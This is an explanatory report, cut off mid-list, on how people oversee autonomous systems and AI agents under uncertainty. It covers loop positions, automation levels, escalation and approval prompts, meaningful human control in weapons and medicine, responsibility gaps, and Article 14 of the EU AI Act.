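# Human Control of Autonomous Systems Under Uncertainty: How Oversight and Escalation Work in Practice

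## Background: autonomy, human roles and uncertainty

Human control of autonomous systems consists of the arrangements people use to supervise, approve, correct or stop machines and programs that act on their own. Such systems fly aircraft, drive cars, sort benefit claims, read medical scans, select military targets and, more recently, operate computers. Organisations that deploy them often promise that a person will stay in control and that the system will escalate when it is unsure, meaning that it will pass the decision to that person instead of acting.

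An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. This broad definition includes both an autopilot and a program that applies fixed rules to benefit claims without using artificial intelligence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of software and robotic agents, defines autonomy more narrowly, as sustained, goal-directed control in which a system selects and revises its actions under delegated authority.

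Autonomy in either sense is different from intelligence. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. They look instead at what changes a system may make and with whose permission, how long its goals and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. One short command to a live banking system may do more damage than hours of activity in a resettable simulator.

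### The positions a person can hold

A person is in the loop when the system does not act until that person approves. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can stop the action before it takes effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the distinction causally. If a process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and the contribution is "constitutive". If the process produces a decision by default every time, but the person could prevent, modify or override it, the person is on the loop and the contribution is "corrective". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts this taxonomy and concludes from it that oversight in the strict sense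 happens on the loop. Most definitions of human oversight are looser and include anyone who supervises a system to notice and correct its failures, whether in or on the loop. Meaningful human control is a more demanding concept, which requires that outcomes depend on human reasons and that someone can fairly be held responsible for them.

The two positions differ in practice when the person does nothing. If a person in the loop doesn't answer a request, the system doesn't take the action, but if a person on the loop isn't paying attention, the system goes ahead. Inaction is sometimes harmless, as when a payment can wait until Monday, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for an answer. Designers of machines that cannot pause therefore look for a safe fallback state, a condition such as a stopped vehicle that the system can reach on its own if no person responds.

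Baum and Laux also raise the case of a person who monitors attentively and deliberately does not intervene. That person contributes nothing causally to the output, and Baum and Laux leave the value of such vigilance to a separate, normative analysis. In practice, a log without interventions also looks the same whether or not the supervisor was paying attention.

Some of the confusion around "human in the loop" comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's answers help train the model. The user of a software agent (a language model connected to tools, so that its output can edit a file or send a message) may now do all three in one session. The label is also applied to many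 systems in which a person makes the decisions and the software only advises, which *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) prefers to call "AI-in-the-loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also found that the phrase covers a wide range of roles, and urged policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine rather than carelessly insert a person into it.

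Nearly all participants interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described in-the-loop work as the current default, and many expected a shift to on-the-loop supervision as confidence grows. One interviewee, who worked in defence surveillance, was an exception because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. These are practitioners' expectations, not measurements of how anyone supervises a system today.

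### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before software agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. In the form that later writers usually reproduce, they run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
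2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it.
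10. The computer decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants.

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. The computer's recommendation and the screen showing it may be identical at both levels. The only difference is that, if the person does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person may be able to reverse an action but has no assured chance to prevent it.

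In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced a single scale of automation levels with four stages of work, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that reads medical scans may automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the treatment. They also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so automating one stage also changes the work left to people.

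Neither scale specifies which level a designer should choose. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the 1978 levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never meant as design guidance. A one-dimensional scale is also poorly suited to cases where automation and human control increase together. For example, a camera drone that holds its own position in the wind leaves its pilot freer to compose the shot.

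A middle level of automation is not automatically a safe compromise. In the simulated control task reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and computers generating options jointly did significantly worse than either did alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but overall performance rose only slightly. This is one laboratory task, but it counts against the assumption that pairing a person with a machine combines their strengths.

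### Kinds of uncertainty

The promise that a system will consult a person "when it is unsure" covers at least three different situations.

A system can be uncertain about the facts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An automated welfare system finds income records that conflict with the income a claimant declared. Better information would resolve this uncertainty, and a caseworker can often get it by asking the claimant or an employer.

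Operators may also be uncertain whether the model is reliable in a particular situation. A self-driving car may depend on road markings, which are missing or damaged on some roads. The car may then misread a situation that would be plain to any human driver. This uncertainty is harder to act on because the system may not detect it. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the model is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence.

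Finally, a system can be uncertain about what the people in charge want. Suppose someone tells a software agent to book the cheapest flight, and it saves ten pounds but requires a night in an airport. The agent may have every fare correct and be excellent at booking flights, but not know whether the traveller would accept the overnight wait to save ten pounds. If neither the instruction nor the traveller's past choices reveal this, the agent has to ask.

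Different people can resolve these doubts. The traveller can settle the question about the flight but could not say whether a vision model copes with glare, and an engineer who knows the vision model has no special insight into a claimant's income. Escalating to the wrong person may produce an answer without reducing the uncertainty.

The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on without passing the decision to a person, particularly if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for escalation. The deferral rule is the part of the design that determines which cases go to a person.

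### How a decision reaches a person

Zhu and Cai observe that whoever delegates a task to an agent may remain available "for clarification, approval, or takeover". These three kinds of involvement begin in different ways. A company that uses a software agent to pay invoices might rely on all of them.

The agent may start the exchange. For example, when it finds two invoices with the same number but different amounts, it holds the payment and sends the question to a reviewer, the person who decides escalated cases. This works only if the agent detects that something is wrong.

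A rule may require approval whether or not the agent is uncertain. If the company requires a manager to approve every payment above £10,000, each such payment triggers an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one specific action before the system carries it out. This is also escalation, although it is started by a check on the agent rather than by the agent itself. The rule works even when the agent is confident and wrong, but it covers only the cases its writer foresaw, so it would not stop a fraudulent payment of £9,000.

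A person may also intervene unprompted. For example, an accountant sees a payment going to an unfamiliar account and halts the agent. This doesn't require a rule that anticipated the problem or an agent that detected it, but the accountant must be watching and must act before the money leaves. For vehicles and other moving machines, this person is the operator, who supervises in real time and may have to take over. The transfer of control from the running machine to the operator is called a handover, which the machine can also request. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

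In practice, designers combine these arrangements. Agents make most routine decisions, and people step in for exceptions, high-risk actions and cases that need contextual judgement, according to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. This division of labour seems sensible, and it also means that people see few ordinary cases and many awkward ones.

### The ironies of automation

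*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the trouble with that division in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are often the hard ones, and automation has removed the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

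Such an operator faces several problems at once when taking over. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one, overshooting and correcting rather than bringing the process smoothly to a new setting with few actions. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than average.

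Watching for the failure is no easier. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that organisations install the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

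The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) similarly reported that automation over the previous fifteen years had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on existing psychology and engineering studies, and does not measure how often takeovers fail. Some of the evidence she cites favours automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, but became less effective under time pressure. A reviewer with an afternoon to study a case therefore has a much better chance than a driver with a few seconds. Her remedies included regular hands-on practice, simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping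 is simple and cheap. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need a person. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

### The arithmetic of a stopped action

An escalated decision has to survive several steps before it protects anyone, and a simple multiplication shows how losses at each step add up. The formula is this report's own and comes from none of the works cited:

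**share of dangerous actions stopped = share escalated × share of those that the reviewer recognises × share of those stopped in time**

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a system escalates 90% of its dangerous actions, the reviewer recognises 80% of those as dangerous, and the reviewer's refusal takes effect in time in 95% of the recognised cases. The safeguard then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%, of dangerous actions. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, 100 never reach the reviewer, the reviewer mistakenly approves 180, and 36 go through because the refusal takes effect too late. In total, 316 go ahead, even though each step works at least 80% of the time.

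The middle factor, the detection rate, falls when reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The last factor depends on authority. If the reviewer has no power to refuse, or a refusal does not stop the action, that factor is zero and so is the product. For an operator on the loop, the first factor is instead the share of dangerous actions that show up on whatever the operator is watching.

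The multiplication is exact if each share is measured among the cases left after the previous step. If the shares come from different studies, the result is an estimate, because the dangerous actions that a system escalates may be the obvious ones, which reviewers also recognise most easily. The formula also leaves out the losses that result when reviewers delay or refuse harmless actions.

Raising one factor can lower another. If the system in the example escalated every action, the first factor would rise from 0.9 to 1, but the reviewer would also have to check many more harmless requests. If that reduced the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.5, the share stopped would fall from 68% to about 48%.

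## What makes human control meaningful

A nurse, an officer or a clerk may have the power to refuse everything a machine proposes and still have almost no influence on what it does. In debates about weapons, campaigners began to ask for "meaningful" human control to rule out this kind of empty approval. Philosophers and engineers have since tried to turn the phrase into checkable conditions.

### From weapons policy to general use

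*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, responded to two UK government positions that were hard to reconcile. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said that letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The two positions are compatible only if "human control" includes setting a mission's limits and then letting the machine act on its own. Article 36 considered this too little control, because nobody expects a weapon to operate without some limits set by a person.

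Article 36 instead asked for human control over each individual attack. The people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the target was proposed and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who judge the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

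Horowitz and Scharre's primer *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) gave more weight to preparation. They wanted a properly tested weapon and an operator trained to use it, as well as an informed and conscious decision by that operator. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) extended this to the whole life of a weapon. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. They also saw a risk in the law's lack of a practical definition of "attack". If strikes on scattered objects of one type over a wide area counted as a single attack, one human decision would cover them all, and the commander would know very little about any one place.

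Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly signalled a need for further definition. This vagueness helped the phrase "meaningful human control" to spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, list its "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons many states took an interest in it. Other campaigners also adopted it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Researchers have since applied the phrase to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

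The practice that Article 36 had in mind is real. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and other reporting from 2024, describes officers who were in the loop by any definition but approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic, and they neither examined nor understood how the system classified people.

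### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to explain what such officers lack. It starts from the philosophy of free will, which concerns when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a power to act independently of prior causes. Compatibilists deny this and hold that a person is responsible when the right kind of causal process produces the action.

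The compatibilists Fischer and Ravizza proposed in 1998 that the right kind of process gives a person "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the mechanism that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons: when there is a strong reason to act or to refrain, the mechanism can detect it and produce the right behaviour in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that helping is right, but be unable to step outside because the phobia has made the mechanism unresponsive to that reason.

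The second condition is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. The agent sees that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted the coin as their method and cannot blame it for the outcome. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but those reasons belong to someone else.

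Neither condition requires the mechanism to be inside a person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt both conditions to a process that includes machines and many people.

### Tracking and tracing

The first condition for meaningful human control is "tracking", which requires a system to be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend.

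The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man watching a tennis final leaves the room when one player is about to win, and returns to see that player win match point. Rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same two players. Play later resumes and the same player wins. The man's belief about the winner was true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if the player had lost. In Nozick's account, knowledge requires a belief that tracks the fact, meaning that the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false.

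The same test exposes a machine that is right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence of tracking. Better evidence comes from cases where the relevant feature and the one that usually accompanies it don't occur together.

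The second condition, "tracing," requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. The name refers to tracing responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive.

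Responsibility for what a machine does can often be traced to people other than its operator. Before relying on a collision-avoidance system, a pilot has a duty to check that it will allow the right action in an emergency. But the pilot must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has failed in their work, that person may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make the pilot's check possible without undue difficulty.

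### Two hospitals

An approval button has little to do with these conditions, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that a hospital uses a program to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a nurse must press "approve" before each patient joins the queue. The program learned from old records in which most gravely ill patients came by ambulance, so it gives great weight to how a patient arrived. A man with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, walks in, and the program ranks him near the bottom. If he had come by ambulance with the same pulse and temperature, it would have ranked him near the top. The ranking is right for most patients, but it does not track how ill they are.

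Tracing fails as well, because nobody both understands the program and feels responsible for the queue. The vendor's engineers know about the ambulance effect but assume that nurses will correct for it and that the queue is the hospital's responsibility. The nurse knows she answers for the queue, but nobody has told her about the effect, and she can't discover it herself with a new name on the screen every minute. The managers bought the program because they believed it weighed symptoms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in the military, between programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

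The nurse can refuse the program's placing of the man, and she probably would if she happened to look up and see him shivering. But her approval of the other placings adds only her name to the program's output.

A second hospital has no approval step. Its senior emergency physician and the nurses specify which symptoms and vital signs move a patient up the queue, and engineers test the ranking on walk-in and ambulance patients in similar condition. The program remeasures waiting patients at intervals and moves up anyone who is getting worse. If the physicians change their minds about which patients need faster attention, they change the rule, and the queue changes with it. The senior physician knows that the sensors give poor readings for some patients, has arranged for staff to check those patients by hand, and accepts that she must answer for mistakes. Both conditions plausibly hold, although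 nobody approves each patient's place in the queue.

No one can claim more than "plausibly", because each condition is a matter of degree and the acceptable threshold depends on the purpose. The second hospital will also make errors, and without a reviewer it has given up one chance to catch them. Control in this sense makes a system answerable to human reasons, but how many dangerous actions that control stops is a separate, empirical question.

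Weapons specialists disagree about this result. Some, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The lawyer Mark Roorda has argued that commanders can keep sufficient control by properly following an existing targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that current procedures achieve it, because an official duty to assess a weapon does not give anyone the ability to do so. Before deployment, a general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

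### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When no one meets the tracing condition, harm may occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or control.

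War crimes illustrate the responsibility gap, since a conviction usually requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the defences that people involved with the weapon might offer, all of which may be true. The commander might say that the weapon made a bizarre error of perception that nobody could have expected. The engineers might say that they could not test it against every possible battlefield, and the officials who reviewed it might say that their role was limited.

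Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that there is no gap if commanders deploy such weapons only where they can identify conditions that make the attack permissible. A commander who deploys one elsewhere is responsible for the damage. Her reply depends on how well the commander can judge those conditions. Johannes Himmelreich makes the requirement precise by saying that a commander controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the commander must then be confident that the battlefield resembles their mental picture of it. In a crowded and changing place, that confidence is often unjustified. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the suggestion that a state could simply pay for all damage regardless of fault, because compensation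 does not punish an individual for a crime.

In other cases, the wrong person is blamed. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

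The first hospital could end up with either problem. If the man with sepsis dies, an inquiry may find that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, and hold nobody responsible. Or it may see the nurse's name beside the approval and blame the nurse without looking further. An approval log makes it easier to blame the nurse, and the log looks like accountability to an outsider.

### Four properties for designers

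Tracking and tracing are abstract, and an engineer could reasonably ask what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties of a system made up of people and AI:

1. The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
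3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, and their responsibility is in proportion to both.
4. Explicit links connect the actions of the AI to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends the car industry's concept of an "operational design domain", the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which a driving system can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to function. A hiring program may be technically able to score any video interview, but the employer and the applicants have moral reasons to keep it from scoring some of them.

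The second property concerns failures that no single component causes. A driver may believe that the car is steering while the car's software is in a mode that leaves steering to the driver. The car could then leave the road even if the driver and the software each acted correctly on their own assumption about who was steering.

The third property is the most directly relevant to crumple zones. The proposal adopts a rule from research on shared control of vehicles: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Ability includes having enough time and the right tools. A driver who receives a warning in the last second may have full authority over the car but too little ability to use it, so holding them fully responsible would be unfair. A manager who merely signs off a program's hiring recommendations is in a similar position.

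The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that someone had the right understanding. It also requires designers and managers to record the decisions that matter, so that an investigator can later connect what the system did to what a person decided. In the first hospital, the record would include the vendor's decision to accept the ambulance effect, along with the nurse's clicks.

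Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with an automated car and a hiring system. The properties are reasoned proposals, and the two examples do not test whether people control a system any better when it has them. The group also acknowledges that the first property will be hard to satisfy, because people disagree about morals and many of the relevant considerations are hard to measure.

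### Conditions on the overseer

A well-designed system may still have a poor supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person whose job is to reduce the risks a system creates is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They have only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or their organisation routinely ignores their objections. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through, which exhaustion or monotonous work can remove. Finally, they need fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admissions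 program may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to reject applicants whom the program had ranked fairly.

The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' definition of moral responsibility, so in their view effective oversight is responsibility plus fitting intentions. The last condition is their main addition, since tracking and tracing don't rule out a supervisor who understands the system perfectly and doesn't care. Intentions can also worsen without malice. If staff must write a report each time they override a program, some will let a bad output through because they doubt they can explain the override well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to exclude people with conflicting interests, but can make fitting intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

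Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, which can hide a difference from the 2018 account. Their conditions apply to someone who is already supervising. The physician in the second hospital could meet the tracing condition on a day she isn't at work, but she could not stop a bad placing that day. The nurse in the first hospital has causal power over every placing but lacks the epistemic access she needs. Higher pay, a stronger sense of duty or a larger "refuse" button would not give her that access.

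### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons count as "relevant" under the tracking condition. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority rather than its passenger's view of the speed limit. A system may therefore be under meaningful human control while disregarding the wishes of the person nearest to it, as long as it responds to the reasons of the right people, such as designers or legislators.

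They accept the uncomfortable consequence that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack for that reason. Both conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants, in line with the commander's reasons, and the commander understands it completely. They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but was not meant to be sufficient, and that in this case it is at least clear who is guilty.

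The reply is consistent, but it limits how far the people affected by a system can rely on the phrase "meaningful human control." In a hospital, the managers may want to meet a waiting-time target, the nurses to keep the corridor clear, and the patients to be seen before they get worse. A program that followed the managers' target would be responsive to human reasons, but an assurance that it is under meaningful human control is of little use to a patient who doesn't know whose reasons it follows. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers consult the people concerned, through interviews and workshops, before defining the system's moral domain. Consultation does not end the disagreement, but it brings it out while there is still time to discuss it.

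### Whether control and responsibility are one aim

Jovana Davidovic argues in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023) that people who call for meaningful control often fail to say what the control is for. Safety and responsibility are different purposes and may require different arrangements. For example, a lift's emergency brake can be extremely reliable even if nobody in the building understands it, while a commander can accept full responsibility for a missile that often misses.

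Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing ensures someone in the chain is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as identifying someone to blame afterwards. This is a reasonable expectation about behaviour, but a person may sincerely accept responsibility for a system and still miss its errors.

In a drone oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. People's sense of involvement thus roughly follows the conditions that philosophers set for responsibility. The finding concerns how people feel about a crash, so it cannot show that a real choice makes crashes rarer. According to *Don't blame me*, overseers need knowledge and real options if their purpose is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes,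 but these may matter less if the aim is only to improve performance.

It seems best to judge each arrangement separately on safety and on how fairly it allocates responsibility. The first hospital's approval step might make care slightly safer by catching a few errors, while allocating responsibility less fairly than having no approval step.

### A graded model for weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini name three roles that people must keep in the use of force. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person can be held criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes life-and-death decisions. The third role would remain even if machines made fewer errors than soldiers, because it is based on respect for the people attacked.

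They argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They sort weapons by what is left for the person to do, using a scale adapted from one by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

| What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Everywhere, as the default |
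| Approves a target that a program has selected | By agreed exception: targets that people already chose at the planning stage, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Supervises, and can override the program and abort | By agreed exception: defence against objects, such as incoming shells |
| Sets goals in advance and then has no further part | Not meaningful control, unless the limits of space and time are very tight |

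The exceptions would need agreement among states and would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The ability to learn, move in swarms or circle for hours in search of a target would be a reason for stricter control. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for radar sources, and in that time an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school.

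The third row treats approving a target as a weaker form of control than choosing among several, which is striking for anyone who takes an approval prompt as the model of human control. A person who chooses has to compare the targets, while a person who approves one can simply agree. Supervision with a veto ranks lower still, partly because faster weapons would leave the supervisor with only the illusion of control.

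Armed forces have sometimes applied similar standards themselves. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile found its own targets within an area a person had marked out. This conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

### Deciding in advance

Some people argue that humans have to exercise control earlier because combat has become too fast for real-time decisions. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commands work through the moral and legal questions before a battle and set down how autonomous weapons are to behave. The aim is to let the weapons act quickly while a person remains responsible for what they do. It also suggests that commanders may suffer less moral injury if the weapons act in line with their values.

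Under the 2018 account, a directive could satisfy both conditions because it gives the weapon reasons to track and identifies a person who understood the plan and accepted responsibility for it. But a directive, like an approval rule, covers only what its author foresaw. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch government position that located control at the planning stage. They argue that planning-stage control may work for targets that people know about and can map with reasonable certainty, but is largely unhelpful for targets that appear during the mission. Roff and Moyes would reject it for a different reason, because they read the law as requiring a human judgement on each attack, at the lowest level of command where such judgements arise.

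Which side of the dispute is right depends on how much the situation can change between the decision and the action. On the open sea, an instruction given in the morning may still be sound in the afternoon. In a city, it may be out of date within minutes, and relying on it is then safe only if the weapon can detect the change and escalate the decision to a person.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

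*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether control over the machine is the right thing to look for. It notes that most writing on the loss of control to AI never defines control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

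They break control down into four aspects. People must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for enough capacity to deal with the disturbances the environment produces. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with one another and with the overall goal.

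The third aspect covers a failure that tracking and tracing can miss. People may lose control because a machine produces more disturbances than they can handle, even if the machine gains none. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence. A judge in such a court keeps the same formal powers. Reviewers can lose control in the same way if escalated cases arrive faster than they can read them, even if every request is honest and each reviewer is competent.

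On this view, saying that "a human" is in control is incomplete without saying who and at what level. The first hospital may reliably achieve its goal of moving patients through the building while the nurse no longer has any influence over who goes first.

The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, reject this approach. They regard control over complex social systems as a fantasy because outsiders can only disturb such systems, never command them. The reply is that observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions so that it tends towards a desired result is already control, if imperfect. But this broad definition lets whoever sets the goals decide what counts as "reliable", and it applies equally to companies and to sufficiently goal-directed AI systems. It can therefore explain how a person loses influence, but not who ought to have had that influence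 or who should be accountable for the result.

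## How law and policy assign authority to humans

Laws on human control divide the work among several parties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" develops a system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it and assigns people to oversee it. Data protection law focuses instead on the person a decision affects, and weapons policy focuses on the commander who uses force.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

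The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The rest fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, credit scoring and asylum.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which range from risk management and data governance to accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore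 intended as a final safeguard on a system that already works well.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. They must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things, which a program that ranks job applicants can illustrate:

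- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** A recruiter might need to know that the program handles career breaks badly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The recruiter should know that people tend to rely too much on a ranking once they have seen it.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 might mean a 70% chance of succeeding in the job, or a better result than 70% of applicants.
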